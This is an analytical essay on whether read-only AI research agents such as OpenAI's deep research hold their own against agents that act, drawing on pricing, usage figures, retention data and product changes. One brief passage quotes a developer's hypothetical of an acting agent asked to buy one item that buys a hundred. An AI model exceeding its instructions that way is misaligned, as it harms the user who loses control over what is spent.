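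Gwern's argument does count against read-only products in one respect, because some information is available only to a visitor who does something. A hotel's website, for example, may show August prices only after someone has entered dates. Sequoia Capital's July interview has two examples from OpenAI's own products. Sun explained that a restaurant's free tables usually appear only in a full graphical browser, and Fulford said that access to paywalled sources was one of the biggest requests from users of deep research. For both, the agent needs a browser that can click, fill in forms and use a login, and that browser can also place an order. A company that only wants its research agent to read better may therefore end up building most of an acting agent, even if no customer has asked for one that can buy things.

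### What OpenAI said it was building

OpenAI built an acting agent deliberately. In its February 2025 launch post for deep research, it already looked forward to "asynchronous, real-world research and execution" in ChatGPT, with deep research doing the investigating and Operator taking the actions. About three weeks later, Tobin told Sequoia Capital that the two products were "pretty disconnected" for the moment. He expected an "ultimate agent" that could search the web, use a computer and do the other things people want from a human assistant.

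OpenAI worked on research agents and acting agents at the same time, but the research work produced good results sooner. The company released Operator, an acting agent, about two weeks before deep research. According to Casey Chu, who worked on Operator, OpenAI's attempts to train agents to use a computer go back to about 2017 and a project called World of Bits.

Still, the deep research team chose to begin with research, and Fulford has given several reasons. In the February interview, she recalled that about a year earlier OpenAI had been doing well at training models to reason about maths and science. She said the team wanted to apply the method to longer, more ordinary jobs, and that "a lot of people do tasks that require a lot of online research". At the forum event in March, she added that the team had looked for economically valuable tasks that users would care about, and she did not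 mention transactions in either explanation.

Safety appears in a later account, Sequoia Capital's *How OpenAI Built its Groundbreaking Deep Research Product ft. Isa Fulford*, an AI-written summary of a talk Fulford gave in May. It reports that what she called "read-only agents" offered a more constrained start, with fewer safety considerations than agents that act. In July, speaking from experience, she said deep research "was read only, so there's kind of a limit" to the harm it could do, for example by leaking data. An acting agent asked to buy one item, she said, might buy a hundred to make sure the customer is satisfied.

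So there is decent evidence that OpenAI saw reading as the easier and safer place to start, and planned to go further. But going further could mean either taking actions or doing original research. At the forum event, OpenAI presented a scale with five levels: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. Agents are "systems that can take actions", while innovators help to invent things. Fulford connected deep research with both. She argued that nobody can do original research in a field without being able to summarise the existing work. An AI that finds a new proof or hypothesis could deliver it as text, as deep research does with a report, so it would not need the ability to shop or send email.

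A maker's plan is also weak evidence of whether the research product needed the acting one. Deep research attracted users before OpenAI joined it with Operator. OpenAI reported in July 2025 that many of the queries people had tried on Operator were "actually better suited for deep research". Operator's whole purpose was to act, so this suggests that even among its users, much of the demand was for information.

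Chu gave a rather different account of what seems to be the same analysis. A colleague had looked at what people asked Operator to do and found many requests of the deep research type. But the example Chu gave was "Research this trip for me, then book it", and a deep research agent can do only the first half of that. Neither account includes numbers, so it is unclear whether most of the queries ended with the research, which would support the read-only product, or went on to a booking, which would support the merger. Either way, OpenAI had a reason to combine the products, since users were evidently unsure which one to pick.

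### Three meanings of "stepping stone"

People who call deep research a stepping stone may mean that it gave acting agents their skills, that it brought in the money and trust to launch them, or that companies were bound to leave it behind. These claims need different evidence, and someone can accept one without the others.

The claim about skills has the most support. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent with the same kind of reinforcement learning as deep research, and included research tasks alongside bookings and purchases. Sun told Sequoia Capital that there were "lots of positive transfers" between the kinds of task. Fulford said that o3 is "good at searching because it's trained with the same tools and browsing datasets", although that shows only that research training helps with more research. Chu recalled that acting took two or perhaps three years of separate work before the model understood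 web pages well enough for reinforcement learning to be useful. A proper test would train two acting agents with the same computing power, include research tasks in the training of only one, and compare how well they make bookings. Even a clear result would not count against the research product, because a company can reuse what it learned and still sell reports.

To show that deep research funded acting agents, someone would need accounts that separate its income from other subscription income and compare it with the cost of running the feature. That cost was considerable, as OpenAI described deep research at launch as "very compute intensive". Trust is even harder to measure. The developers tried to earn it with citations and with questions at the start of each job, and ChatGPT agent also asked questions. But a user who trusts an AI to report the price of a room may not trust it with a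 credit card. Researchers would need to follow users over time and check whether those who began with deep research later gave acting agents more permissions than similar people who had not. The two groups would have to be similar because enthusiasts tend to try everything early.

Of the three claims, only the claim that companies were bound to leave read-only research behind would, if true, mean that such research can't survive competition. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI companies build agents because users want them and it makes business sense. That may well be true, but demand for agents can grow without demand for reports shrinking. Better evidence would be that customers with both a read-only agent and a reliable acting agent choose the acting one even when they only want to know something. It would also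 be evidence if several companies withdrew their read-only versions, including some that have no acting agent to promote.

OpenAI's merger cannot establish this, because it was one company carrying out a plan it had already announced, and the company kept the original research mode. Keeping that mode is only weak evidence against it, though, because a company whose agent can also write reports can easily leave a read-only option in the menu long after most customers have stopped choosing it.

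## Whether customers pay for research without action

A company can add deep research to a product's menu at little expense, so its presence there is weak evidence that anyone wants a read-only product. Payment would be better evidence, but ChatGPT users get deep research as part of a monthly plan. The closest thing to a price is the plan's fee divided by the number of reports it allows.

### What a subscription charged for a report

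OpenAI launched deep research on February 2, 2025, only for subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, its $200 plan, with a limit of 100 queries a month. On February 25, it gave subscribers to the $20 Plus plan ten queries a month and raised the Pro limit to 120. Two months later, it raised both limits again and gave free users five queries a month.

| Date in 2025 | Monthly fee | Queries a month | Fee divided by queries |
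|---|---|---|---|
| February 2 | $200 | 100 | $2.00 |
| February 25 | $20 | 10 | $2.00 |
| February 25 | $200 | 120 | $1.67 |
| April 24 | $20 | 25 | $0.80 |
| April 24 | $200 | 250 | $0.80 |

The last column is a ceiling, and only for people who used their whole allowance. Let $F$ be the monthly fee, $\alpha$ the share of it that a subscriber pays for deep research rather than for everything else in the plan, and $n$ the number of reports they run. Each report then costs them

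$$p = \frac{\alpha F}{n}$$

A subscriber who used the full launch allowance of 100 reports paid at most $2 for each, or 50 cents if they attributed only a quarter of the $200 fee to deep research. Someone who subscribed only for deep research and ran five reports paid $40 for each. Further reports within the allowance cost subscribers nothing extra, so even heavy use doesn't show that they would pay for reports separately.

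The drop from $2 to 80 cents also overstates how much cheaper the original product became. OpenAI could afford the larger allowances because ChatGPT switched users to a lightweight version, built on a smaller model, when they reached the limit for the full one.

The three weeks before February 25 come closest to a natural test, when a Plus subscriber who wanted OpenAI's deep research had to pay another $180 a month. Engadget's *ChatGPT's Deep Research tool can create reports from hundreds of online sources* pointed out at the time that Google already offered its own version in a $20 plan. It would be useful to know how many people upgraded in those weeks and then returned to Plus once it included deep research. Even that number would be imperfect evidence, because the expensive plan had other benefits and some people upgrade just to try something new.

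A low price can also hide a loss, because a company may charge less than a report costs in order to win subscribers.

### Who uses it, and who comes back

OpenAI's publications on how people use ChatGPT at work mostly concern deep research only indirectly. Its 2025 report, *ChatGPT usage and adoption patterns at work*, breaks down the messages that departments sent in their first 90 days with ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations. Requests for facts and instructions made up 19% to 32% of messages, depending on the department, with finance highest, so people at work clearly want information. But most departments relied on ordinary search, file uploads and data analysis, while deep research was more popular with power users, including research and development teams. OpenAI concluded that advanced features "remain underused" and suggested that employees might not know about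 them or might find them hard to set up. A simpler possible explanation is that most questions at work do not need half an hour of reading.

Later reports also point to a small group of heavy users. In OpenAI's *B2B Signals* (2026), firms at the 95th percentile of AI use send 16 times as many messages per worker to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as the median firm does. The gaps for deep research and ChatGPT agent are also relatively large. Firms that use deep research heavily therefore tend to use acting agents heavily too, which makes it hard to divide OpenAI's business customers into one market for reports and another for agents. The report does include one customer that built its own AI research platform, the investment firm Balyasny Asset Management. About 95% of its investment teams have adopted the platform, and an analysis of central bank speeches that used to take two days now takes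 about 30 minutes. OpenAI picked this example to promote its models, so it shows what a keen customer can do, not what is typical.

OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) found that workers who use deep research and other advanced features report saving more time. In its survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, those who said AI saved them more than ten hours a week used eight times as many credits, OpenAI's measure of consumption, as those who said it saved them none. This may be because deep research saves time, but people with a lot of suitable work may also use every feature more, and people who like AI may give generous estimates. The publication also lists the share of monthly users who have never tried data analysis (19%), reasoning (14%) or search (12%), but not the share who have never tried deep research.

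Retention, the share of users who return, is a better sign of value than first use. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) reports retention for a tool that searches patient records for hospital staff and combines what it finds. The tool provides the same basic service as a deep research agent, reading a lot and reporting back, but it works on patient records instead of the web. Of the users whom the study could follow into the next month, 59.8% came back. The rate was 54.3% in the second month, 47.5% in the third and 45.9% in the sixth.

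The flattening after month three is encouraging, because many workplace tools lose people steadily. But the month-one rate covers 753 people and the month-six rate only 342, because most users had not had the tool for long enough. More importantly, 1,722 of the 2,475 people in the retention analysis first used the tool in July, when access opened across the whole system, and the study could not yet calculate their return rate. The figures therefore describe early adopters, who probably had more use for the tool than the average doctor or nurse. None of them paid for it personally.

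### Companies that live on research

Firms whose main product is research avoid some of the bundling problem, since a customer who only wants an AI to send emails has no reason to buy from them.

The best financial evidence comes from AlphaSense, which sells research on companies and markets to banks, investors and large corporations. AlphaSense (2026) put its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, at more than $600 million in the first quarter of 2026, up from $500 million in October 2025. Observer's *AlphaSense CFO Samantha Greenberg on Wall Street, A.I. Pricing* (2026) cites a report that it had passed $700 million by July. Divided among about 8,000 business customers, that is very roughly $87,500 a year each.

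These customers also tend to spend more over time. Samantha Greenberg, the chief financial officer, told Observer that net revenue retention was above 125%. This measure is what customers from a year ago spend now, divided by what they spent then, so cancellations lower it. If customers responsible for a tenth of the earlier revenue had left, the others would have had to spend 39% more to reach 125%. It would be hard to get that result from a product that people merely found in a menu.

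Some AlphaSense customers may still be paying mainly for its library of more than 500 million business documents, which includes broker research and interviews with industry experts that a general web search can't reach. The company dates from 2011, according to CNA's *Market research firm AlphaSense nearly doubles valuation to $7.5 billion*, and so predates deep research agents by many years. Greenberg said that AI agents now carry out 99% of the research on the platform, about 2 billion actions a year against 20 million by people. But one request to an agent can lead to hundreds of cheap searches, so the agents' share of activity is very weak evidence of what a customer would pay for their work.

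AlphaSense has started to sell credits for particular research workflows in addition to charging per user. Revenue from those credits would show much more directly what customers pay for AI research. Greenberg also said that the company is absorbing considerable AI costs while customers get used to the product, so its current revenue does not prove that research is profitable at current prices.

AlphaSense's newer agent, SuperAnalyst, builds financial models and presentations, which the company presents as going beyond research. But these are still files for the user, and an output-only system can produce them. Customers who want more than a report may not want an agent that acts on outside accounts. In one of Greenberg's examples, a bank employee asked for an analysis of Anthropic's gross margins and received a detailed Excel workbook in minutes, but still had to decide what to do with it.

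OpenEvidence offers doctors a free medical search engine that answers questions from journals and guidelines, with links to the sources. It counted about 18 million clinical consultations in December 2025, up from about 3 million a month a year earlier. Drug and device makers pay for short video advertisements that match what the doctor is searching for, as eWeek's *‘ChatGPT for Doctors’ Startup OpenEvidence Secures $12B Valuation* explains.

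OpenEvidence earns substantial income from advertising. MedCity News' *Thunderstruck By OpenEvidence's $12B Valuation?* (2026) put its annualised revenue above $100 million early in the year. By the autumn, expectations for 2026 revenue had risen to between $400 million and $500 million, according to Realtid's *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA*, a Swedish article that draws on the Financial Times. The article also cites a company figure of more than 42 million questions in one month. At that volume all year, advertisers would pay between 79 and 99 cents per question. The real figure is probably higher, because the service handled fewer questions earlier in the year.

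This happens to be close to the 80 cents per report in OpenAI's plans of April 2025, but the two numbers measure different things. An OpenEvidence answer is a much smaller product than a half-hour report, and the revenue comes from advertisers who want to influence the reader. OpenEvidence shows that research without action can support a large business when its readers are valuable to advertisers. Doctors are an extreme case because they choose which drugs to prescribe, and a student reading about medieval trade would bring in much less.

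Glean and Elicit provide a little more evidence. Glean, which sells search across a company's own information, doubled its annual recurring revenue to $200 million in nine months (Garfinkle, 2025, *Glean hits $200 million ARR, up from $100 million nine months back*). It is a looser comparison, because searching an employer's files is a different service from investigating a question on the web. In June 2026, Elicit, whose AI finds and reviews scientific papers, replaced its separate usage limits for each type of workflow with a monthly pool, since its research agent could now do much more work. A pool makes sense if customers vary in how much research they want, but it doesn't show how many of them pay.

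This is good evidence that some customers pay for research that produces a file and takes no further action. The evidence is strongest for finance, where a better decision can be worth far more than the subscription and the sellers have material that customers cannot easily get elsewhere. It is still weak for general consumers on a $20 plan.

### Acting agents: one retreat and a lot of growth

OpenAI's first attempt to sell a general acting agent to a wide audience went badly. The Information reported that ChatGPT agent peaked at 4 million weekly paying users around its launch in July 2025, then fell below 1 million within months. The peak was about 11% of the 35 million people paying for ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI had hoped that 10% of its weekly users would use the agent. If that goal included people on free plans, it meant 68 million users, and the peak was only 0.6% of all weekly users.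 OpenAI also halved its forecast for 2025 revenue from agents, to $1.4 billion.

The fall in ChatGPT agent's users doesn't show that customers prefer research to action, because the product could also do research, and some of the people who left may have come only for that. OpenAI also calls deep research an agent, so the revenue forecast may include research products as well as ones that act.

OpenAI announced in July 2026 that Codex and ChatGPT Work together had more than 10 million weekly users, less than two weeks after ChatGPT Work came out. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) traces most of the growth to Codex, which had 5 million weekly users at the end of May, 6 million on July 12 and about 8 million a few days later. The total includes people who do not pay, so it is not comparable with the 4 million users of ChatGPT agent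 a year earlier, all of whom paid.

Among businesses, Codex produced 64% of the combined output tokens (words or pieces of words) of Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*. On personal plans, its share was 16.5%, according to Virtualization Review's *Codex study points to works agentic AI future with some surprises* (2026), which also reports that far fewer people use agentic tools than use ChatGPT.

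Tokens exaggerate how often people choose an agent, because an agent writes much more per request. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a chat answer takes 500 tokens and a Codex job takes 50,000. A company where Codex produces 64% of the tokens would then have

$$\frac{0.64/50{,}000}{0.36/500} \approx 0.018$$

There would be about one Codex job for every 56 chat answers. The 64% would still be a sign that employees hand over large pieces of work, but it wouldn't mean that they use Codex more often than ChatGPT.

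Not every user of an acting agent wants it to act. ChatGPT Work can operate desktop software and use connected accounts, but much of its output is spreadsheets, documents and slides. Someone who uses it only to prepare a presentation counts towards the 10 million users, even though a product that only produces files could have done the same job. ChatGPT Work and Codex now include deep research, so a new user count can also include people who ask only for a report.

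Meta's Muse is better evidence of demand for agents that act. Muse is a personal agent that can fill in forms, manage email, book travel and shop, according to NDTV Profit's *Zuckerberg Says Meta's New Muse Wearables Bring 'Personal Superintelligence' Within Reach* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada tried it in the weeks after its launch on September 8, 2026. He said about a quarter of them use it every day, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch*.

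Shopping is the most common use. Asianet Newsable reports that more than a quarter of users average more than $200 per purchase, while Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* reports an average of $200 per purchase. On either account, many people now let an AI spend substantial sums for them. They delegate these purchases even though buying online was already easy, which counts against the idea that customers will happily do the last step themselves because it takes only a few minutes.

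However, most people pay nothing for Muse, and Meta says it is expensive to run. The company plans to charge businesses a fee on the sales that Muse brings them and to sell subscriptions to heavy users. If a shop paid a hypothetical 2% on a $200 purchase, Meta would earn $4, five times the 80 cents per report that a fully used ChatGPT plan brought in. A company with a read-only agent could charge shops for referrals, but this would be harder because it would have to prove that its report led to the sale. Companies might therefore prefer to build acting agents even if users valued the research just as much.

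OpenAI's always-on dots, which came out about three weeks after Muse, have had even less time to show whether people keep using them.

### Why the first agent failed and the later ones grew

The reported explanations for ChatGPT agent's decline differ. The Information's source said that people didn't know what to do with a general agent that uses a browser. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* adds that some users didn't know it existed, and that it was slow, unreliable and open to security problems. The name was also confusing, since ChatGPT already had other features that worked as agents.

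If the main trouble was an unclear purpose, narrower products should do better. OpenAI seems to have drawn this conclusion, because it turned to specialised agents such as Shopping Research, which recommends products. The Decoder describes it as essentially a deep research agent for shopping. So OpenAI responded to the failure of an acting agent partly with another research product, which supports the optimists' view. Codex also has an obvious purpose. Muse fits less well, because it is about as general as ChatGPT agent was. But it has arrangements with companies including Walmart, Expedia and PayPal, and shopping is a purpose people easily understand.

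Better models must also explain some of the growth. Use of OpenAI's agentic tools rose about 2.5 times in the week after the company released GPT-5.6, the model behind ChatGPT Work. But ChatGPT Work launched at almost the same time, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, repeatedly reset users' limits to encourage them. The new model, the new product and the free extra use all increased usage, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed that week.

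Coding and the operation of computer systems or agents account for nearly 75% of the agentic messages in OpenAI's sample of business use. OpenAI argues convincingly that software came first because a codebase gives an agent clear context and tests show quickly whether its work is right. A programmer can let Codex edit files, run the tests and undo a bad change, whereas a traveller whose agent books the wrong week may not get the money back. The popularity of Codex, an acting agent, shows that people want agents to act where mistakes are easy to find and reverse, but it is much weaker evidence that they want agents to act everywhere.

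OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* found that the number of Codex users in organisations who were not developers had grown 189-fold since August 2025. In legal departments, weekly users grew 108-fold from February 2026, compared with fivefold among engineers. Growth this large usually means that the starting number was tiny. But by July, more than a million people were using Codex for work outside software, a minority but no longer a negligible one.

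Reliability and ease of checking together most plausibly explain why Codex caught on and ChatGPT agent didn't. To use ChatGPT agent, people had to trust a slow and unreliable system with open-ended errands, and most found no errand worth the trouble. Codex started with work that the models could already do well and that users could check, then spread from there as the models improved. The later growth fits Gwern's prediction that people would choose agents once agents worked well enough. But it doesn't show that research tools lose customers as acting agents improve, because the same better models also write better reports, and a company can buy both.

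### How to tell the two kinds of demand apart

Existing usage categories are too coarse to show whether customers pay for research without action. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) sorts messages from personal accounts into asking, doing and expressing. "Doing" covers both producing an output and performing a task, so writing a report and booking a hotel can fall into the same category. The data also leave out Codex and business accounts. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and Rakholia (2026) link business accounts to workers' roles and the tasks in their messages. One of their samples contains more than 17 million messages from over 1,500 organisations. They find that people use ChatGPT Enterprise for information synthesis as well as writing, technical work and communication, but synthesis can be either the whole job or the first step of a longer one.

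A company that offers both research agents and acting agents could learn much more from its own logs. Connected apps distinguish reading from writing, so a program can mark each session by whether the agent changed anything outside the conversation. The most useful group to study is people who have already given an agent permission to act. If most of their sessions end with a report or a file, they have a strong need for research even when the agent can act. If they usually go on to a booking or a message, the report was mostly a step toward that action. Some users may read a report and make a purchase by hand an hour later, so researchers would also need to ask a sample of users what they did next.

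Logs cannot show what people would pay for research or action, because the same subscription covers both. To find out, a company would have to sell them separately. It could offer one randomly chosen group of new customers a research-only plan for $20 a month and a $30 plan that adds the ability to act. Suppose that out of 1,000 people, 600 choose research alone, 200 choose the larger plan and 200 buy nothing. Then 800 people will pay at least $20 for a product that includes research, but only 200 think action is worth another $10. The company would show other groups different prices to measure how quickly each kind of demand falls as the price rises. It could offer another group only an action plan with very limited research, to find out how many of the 200 wanted the research at all.

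The trial would have to run for at least six months. Over its first few weeks, ChatGPT agent would have looked like a success.

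## Whether research products have stayed read-only

OpenAI has kept deep research read-only while building acting agents alongside it. Google lets developers decide what its research agent can do, and Microsoft has withdrawn deep research from its consumer app. Anthropic and Perplexity also sell research features and may have taken other approaches.

### What a research run can change

In ChatGPT, a deep research run can read a user's connected accounts but is not supposed to change them. Under OpenAI's rule, the run uses an app's read actions, such as searching a folder or opening a document, but not its write actions, which create, edit, send or delete something. OpenAI had published this rule by June 2026, and its training material from September labels the apps "read-only".

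The read-only rule applies to the deep research run, not to the Drive account or to ChatGPT as a whole. Since August 2026, OpenAI has let users open a Google Drive spreadsheet beside a conversation and, where they have authorised it, have ChatGPT update the original file. Someone could use this to correct the budget for their French trip. A deep research run could then read the same spreadsheet to find out what they can afford in Nice, but it could not change the file. In ordinary conversations, users can also choose when ChatGPT must ask first, with settings that run from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions" for some apps.

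What counts as a read action also depends partly on other companies' programmers. Anyone can build an MCP server, a program that makes data or tools available to an AI model. A server for deep research should offer the two read-only operations, search and fetch. But according to OpenAI's *Building MCP servers for plugins and API integrations*, a server can perform a write action even when it has tagged that action as read-only.

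Suppose a hotel chain's server offers a search for available rooms, and each search holds a room for fifteen minutes to keep the price valid. A deep research agent that compares twenty hotels would then briefly take twenty rooms off the market, while the user would see only a table of prices. ChatGPT asks for confirmation before write actions on such servers, but a search wrongly labeled read-only would presumably get past that check too.

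This is a minor worry for Drive or SharePoint, since large software companies have good reason to label their operations correctly. But when a stranger has quickly built a server, its "read-only" label is little more than the stranger's own claim.

### What OpenAI built around deep research

At launch, deep research could read only the open web and uploaded files, so it had no accounts to change. By July 2025, ChatGPT also had connectors, which are links to a user's accounts on services such as Gmail and GitHub. These were also read-only, even when an acting agent used them. ChatGPT agent, which merged deep research with Operator that month, could look through a connected calendar for a free hour. But OpenAI explained at the time that the user had to log in to the calendar's website through the agent's browser before the agent could add a meeting.

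The merger replaced deep research's simple read-only limit with several more complicated ones. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to ask permission before actions with real consequences, such as purchases, and to refuse high-risk jobs, such as bank transfers. Users had to supervise certain tasks, including sending email. Deep research had needed none of these rules because it couldn't buy or send anything. OpenAI acknowledged that the new agent's overall risk was higher. It kept the original deep research as a separate menu option, so users could still get reports from a read-only system.

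OpenAI continued to improve deep research after ChatGPT agent could do the same job, which suggests that deep research was not only a step toward the newer product. On February 10, 2026, OpenAI let users connect deep research to any app or MCP source and restrict its web searches to sites they trust. A pharmacist, for instance, could connect a subscription database of drug interactions and limit web searches to the medicines regulator's site. The update expanded what deep research could read but did not add write actions.

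OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* now opens with a notice that the agent is no longer available and that users should use ChatGPT Work instead. In its July announcement, *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), OpenAI promised that ChatGPT Work would also take action across a user's apps and files, and that it could keep working on a project for hours. On a desktop computer, it can click, type and move files in the background.

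At first, though, Work could do less on the web than its predecessor. In *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a subscriber complained that Work could open LinkedIn but not continue once the site required a login. Another had used the old agent to try out a website with a test account. Work refused to do this even after the user had logged in by hand, and responded that its browser controls did not allow it to operate a page behind a login.

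OpenAI removed that limit on August 25, 2026, almost seven weeks after the launch. Most people who post in such a thread have a complaint, so it doesn't show how many users cared. But these users already had research and missed the ability to act on websites, so at least for them, a product that could only browse public pages and write documents was no substitute.

Deep research arrived in ChatGPT Work and Codex on September 9. A user types "@Deep Research" or asks for it, and can receive the findings as a document, presentation, spreadsheet or Site, a small shareable website hosted by ChatGPT. Runs count toward the user's Work allowance, and the separate limits in ordinary chat did not change. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention read and write actions, but OpenAI's general rule for deep research has no exception for Work, so a research run there shouldn't change anything in connected apps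 either.

Ordinary chat and Work differ in what can happen after the research run. In ordinary chat, a report on hotels in Nice ends with links, and the traveller books the room. In Work, the traveller can reply "book the second one", and the agent can then open the hotel's website, ask the traveller to log in, fill in the dates, and stop for confirmation before it pays. The research may be as read-only as before, but the system is not output-only, because it can go on to change things in the same conversation.

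### Google leaves the limit to developers

The two agents Google released in April 2026, Deep Research and Deep Research Max, have looser limits than OpenAI's original research models, which accepted only search and fetch tools. According to Google's announcement, *Deep Research Max* (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026), they accept "arbitrary tool definitions" from MCP servers.

By default, Google's agent is read-only. It can search the web, read pages and run code for calculations. Google's developer documentation, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, also gives an example that goes beyond these default tools. The developer connects a server called Deployment Tracker, supplies an access token, and asks the agent to check on the latest deployment, or release of a new version of the company's software.

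This request only involves reading, but a deployment tracker could easily have another tool that cancels a deployment. Google provides an optional setting, `allowed_tools`, that restricts which of a server's tools the agent may call. The agent is read-only if the developer lists only the status check, but without the setting it can presumably cancel deployments too, perhaps without the developer having thought about it.

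Developers can also make the agent more restricted than any of the products of early 2025 by turning off web access, so that it searches only their own data. A law firm could then have it read ten thousand contracts without sending any requests to outside websites. Whether Google's agent has stayed read-only therefore depends on which tools each customer has connected, and only Google and the customers know that.

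The connections that Google advertises are nearly all for reading. Haas and Tadepalli name FactSet, S&P Global and PitchBook, which sell financial data, as partners in designing servers for the agent. OpenAI's examples of connected sources in June 2026 included two of the same companies. Subscribers to a financial database have little in it to change, so a research agent becomes more useful to them by reading better sources, and write access would add almost nothing. This is decent support for the optimists' view that research agents can improve a great deal without gaining the power to act.

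Google also expects the reports to feed other automated systems. Haas and Tadepalli write that the reports are valuable on their own but also serve as "the first step in complex, agentic pipelines". A company can therefore keep its research agent strictly read-only and still build a system that acts. For example, a manufacturer might have the agent investigate its suppliers' finances every night, and a second program could read the reports and suspend orders from any supplier that looked close to bankruptcy. The research agent would have changed nothing itself, but the orders would be suspended before anyone had read its report. The argument for stopping at the report assumes that a person takes the next step.

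### Microsoft's withdrawal

Microsoft retired Deep Research from the consumer version of its Copilot app on August 18, 2026. Subscribers to Microsoft 365 Premium can still create reports with a separate feature called Researcher, according to Microsoft's *Deep Research is being retired in the Copilot app*. Subscribers to the Personal and Family plans can open their old reports in their chat history, but Microsoft does not offer them a replacement.

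Microsoft's removal of Deep Research is the clearest case so far of a large company removing a research product, but it isn't good evidence that companies were bound to leave read-only research behind. Microsoft did not direct its customers to an acting agent. It directed those on one plan to Researcher, another research feature, which it describes as a way to create detailed reports and analyses. It is unclear from the notice whether Researcher can do anything else. If people had abandoned Deep Research because they wanted an AI that acts, Microsoft would have had an obvious reason to recommend one.

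Microsoft gave no reason for the change, so any explanation is a guess, but cost is a plausible one. Google estimates that developers pay $1 to $3 for a typical Deep Research task and $3 to $7 for a Max task. At those prices, ten ordinary reports a month would cost $10 to $30, while a ChatGPT Plus subscription costs $20 and includes much else. Google's prices are not Microsoft's costs, but a company could reasonably decide that half an hour of computing per question belongs in a more expensive plan. Low demand would explain the withdrawal equally well, since there is only weak evidence that ordinary consumers, unlike banks, pay for research.

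### What the BrowseComp scores can show

The claim that deep research gave acting agents their skills needs different evidence. People usually cite BrowseComp, where ChatGPT agent scored 17.4 percentage points higher than deep research. Because ChatGPT agent had a different model as well as tools for acting, its lead can't be attributed to the tools alone.

Let $B(m, t)$ be the score of model $m$ with the set of tools $t$, where 0 stands for deep research and 1 for ChatGPT agent. The gain has two parts:

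$$B(m_1,t_1) - B(m_0,t_0) = \underbrace{B(m_1,t_0) - B(m_0,t_0)}_{\text{new model}} + \underbrace{B(m_1,t_1) - B(m_1,t_0)}_{\text{new tools}}$$

OpenAI published the two scores on the left. Dividing the 17.4 points between the model and the tools would also require $B(m_1, t_0)$, the new model's score with the old tools. If that score were 65%, the model would account for 13.5 points and the tools for 3.9; if it were 55%, the split would be 3.5 and 13.9. Either score is compatible with everything OpenAI reported.

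Even with that score, we wouldn't know how much the power to act had contributed, because the new tools included a terminal for running commands as well as a browser that could click and type. The amount of computing also affects scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, the expert-level test, ChatGPT agent scored 41.6% with one attempt per question. With the same model and tools, it reached 44.4% when OpenAI ran up to eight attempts at once and kept the answer in which the agent was most confident.

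BrowseComp's tasks also don't require a system to change anything, so a browser that clicks can help only by reaching pages that a simpler browser misses. A higher score is evidence that such a browser helps an agent read the web better, but it doesn't measure how well the agent makes bookings.

### When general models caught up

By April 2026, models that companies sell for all kinds of work had far higher BrowseComp scores than the specialised agent of 2025. The Decoder collected the companies' own figures for that spring's models:

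| System | Type | BrowseComp score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research (2025) | Specialised research agent | 51.5% |
| ChatGPT agent (2025) | Acting agent | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | General model | 82.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | General model | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (2026) | General model | 89.3% |

Deep research had failed on almost half of the questions, and GPT-5.4 Pro failed on about one in nine. That gap means much more than the small differences among the 2026 models. Anthropic got its 84% with the model's reasoning turned off, because the model scored higher that way. Google tested the same model with a lot of reasoning and reported a lower score. The Decoder suspects that results also depend on whether a tester uses the model alone or adds the company's own search software.

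Despite these results, special training for research may still be useful. The general models in the table are a year newer than the research agent they beat. Google's comparison of Deep Research Max with its contemporaries was less clear-cut than the one with the previous version, and it left out GPT-5.4 Pro. The Decoder points out that GPT-5.4 is very good at searching the web but that OpenAI had not tuned it for deep research. Writing a long report also takes more than finding one obscure fact, since an agent has to weigh sources that disagree. A fair test would be to train a copy of a general model further on research and have experts compare its reports with the original model's.

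OpenAI's choice of models is perhaps better evidence. The first deep research ran on a version of o3 that OpenAI had trained specially for browsing and data analysis. Neowin's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-5.2 and real-time controls* reports that the company moved the feature to GPT-5.2 in February 2026. It now runs on "the latest models" by default. OpenAI apparently no longer thinks a good research product has to wait for a specially trained version of each model.

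Specialised models for acting are being retired too. *Deprecation notice*, a forum post that passes on an email from OpenAI to developers, lists models due to shut down on July 23, 2026. They include computer-use-preview, which was made for operating a computer, and two models made for searching. General models absorbed both skills, rather than acting agents absorbing research, and companies then built research products and acting products from the same models.

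This weakens one protection that the early research models had, since they worked only with a short list of tools. The general models that replaced them in ChatGPT can also operate browsers and edit files. When such a model researches hotels in Nice, it has the skill to book one but hasn't been given the tools. The read-only limit now depends almost entirely on the software around the model, so developers can easily apply it to any new model or remove it.

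### A setting or a skill

"Deep research" can now refer to either a restricted setting or a skill of an acting agent. In the restricted setting, software disables the model's write actions before the run begins. An acting agent does research as part of a job and can act whenever that seems useful, subject to its rules about asking permission. Both produce a cited report, and a reader probably couldn't tell from the report alone which kind produced it.

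A research run in the restricted setting and an acting agent would handle a request differently if it couldn't be completed by reading alone. For example, a small hotel in Nice might give its August prices only to people who send an enquiry through a form. The restricted run should report that the price wasn't available and suggest that the traveller ask. An acting agent might fill in the form, perhaps after checking with the traveller, and report the price. Its report would be better, but it would have given the hotel the traveller's name and travel dates.

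In ordinary chat, ChatGPT's deep research is restricted in how it can use connected apps. The version in ChatGPT Work is harder to classify, because the same restriction should apply during the run, but an acting agent is in control before and after it. Someone who asks Work to research a subject without invoking Deep Research is using only the skill.

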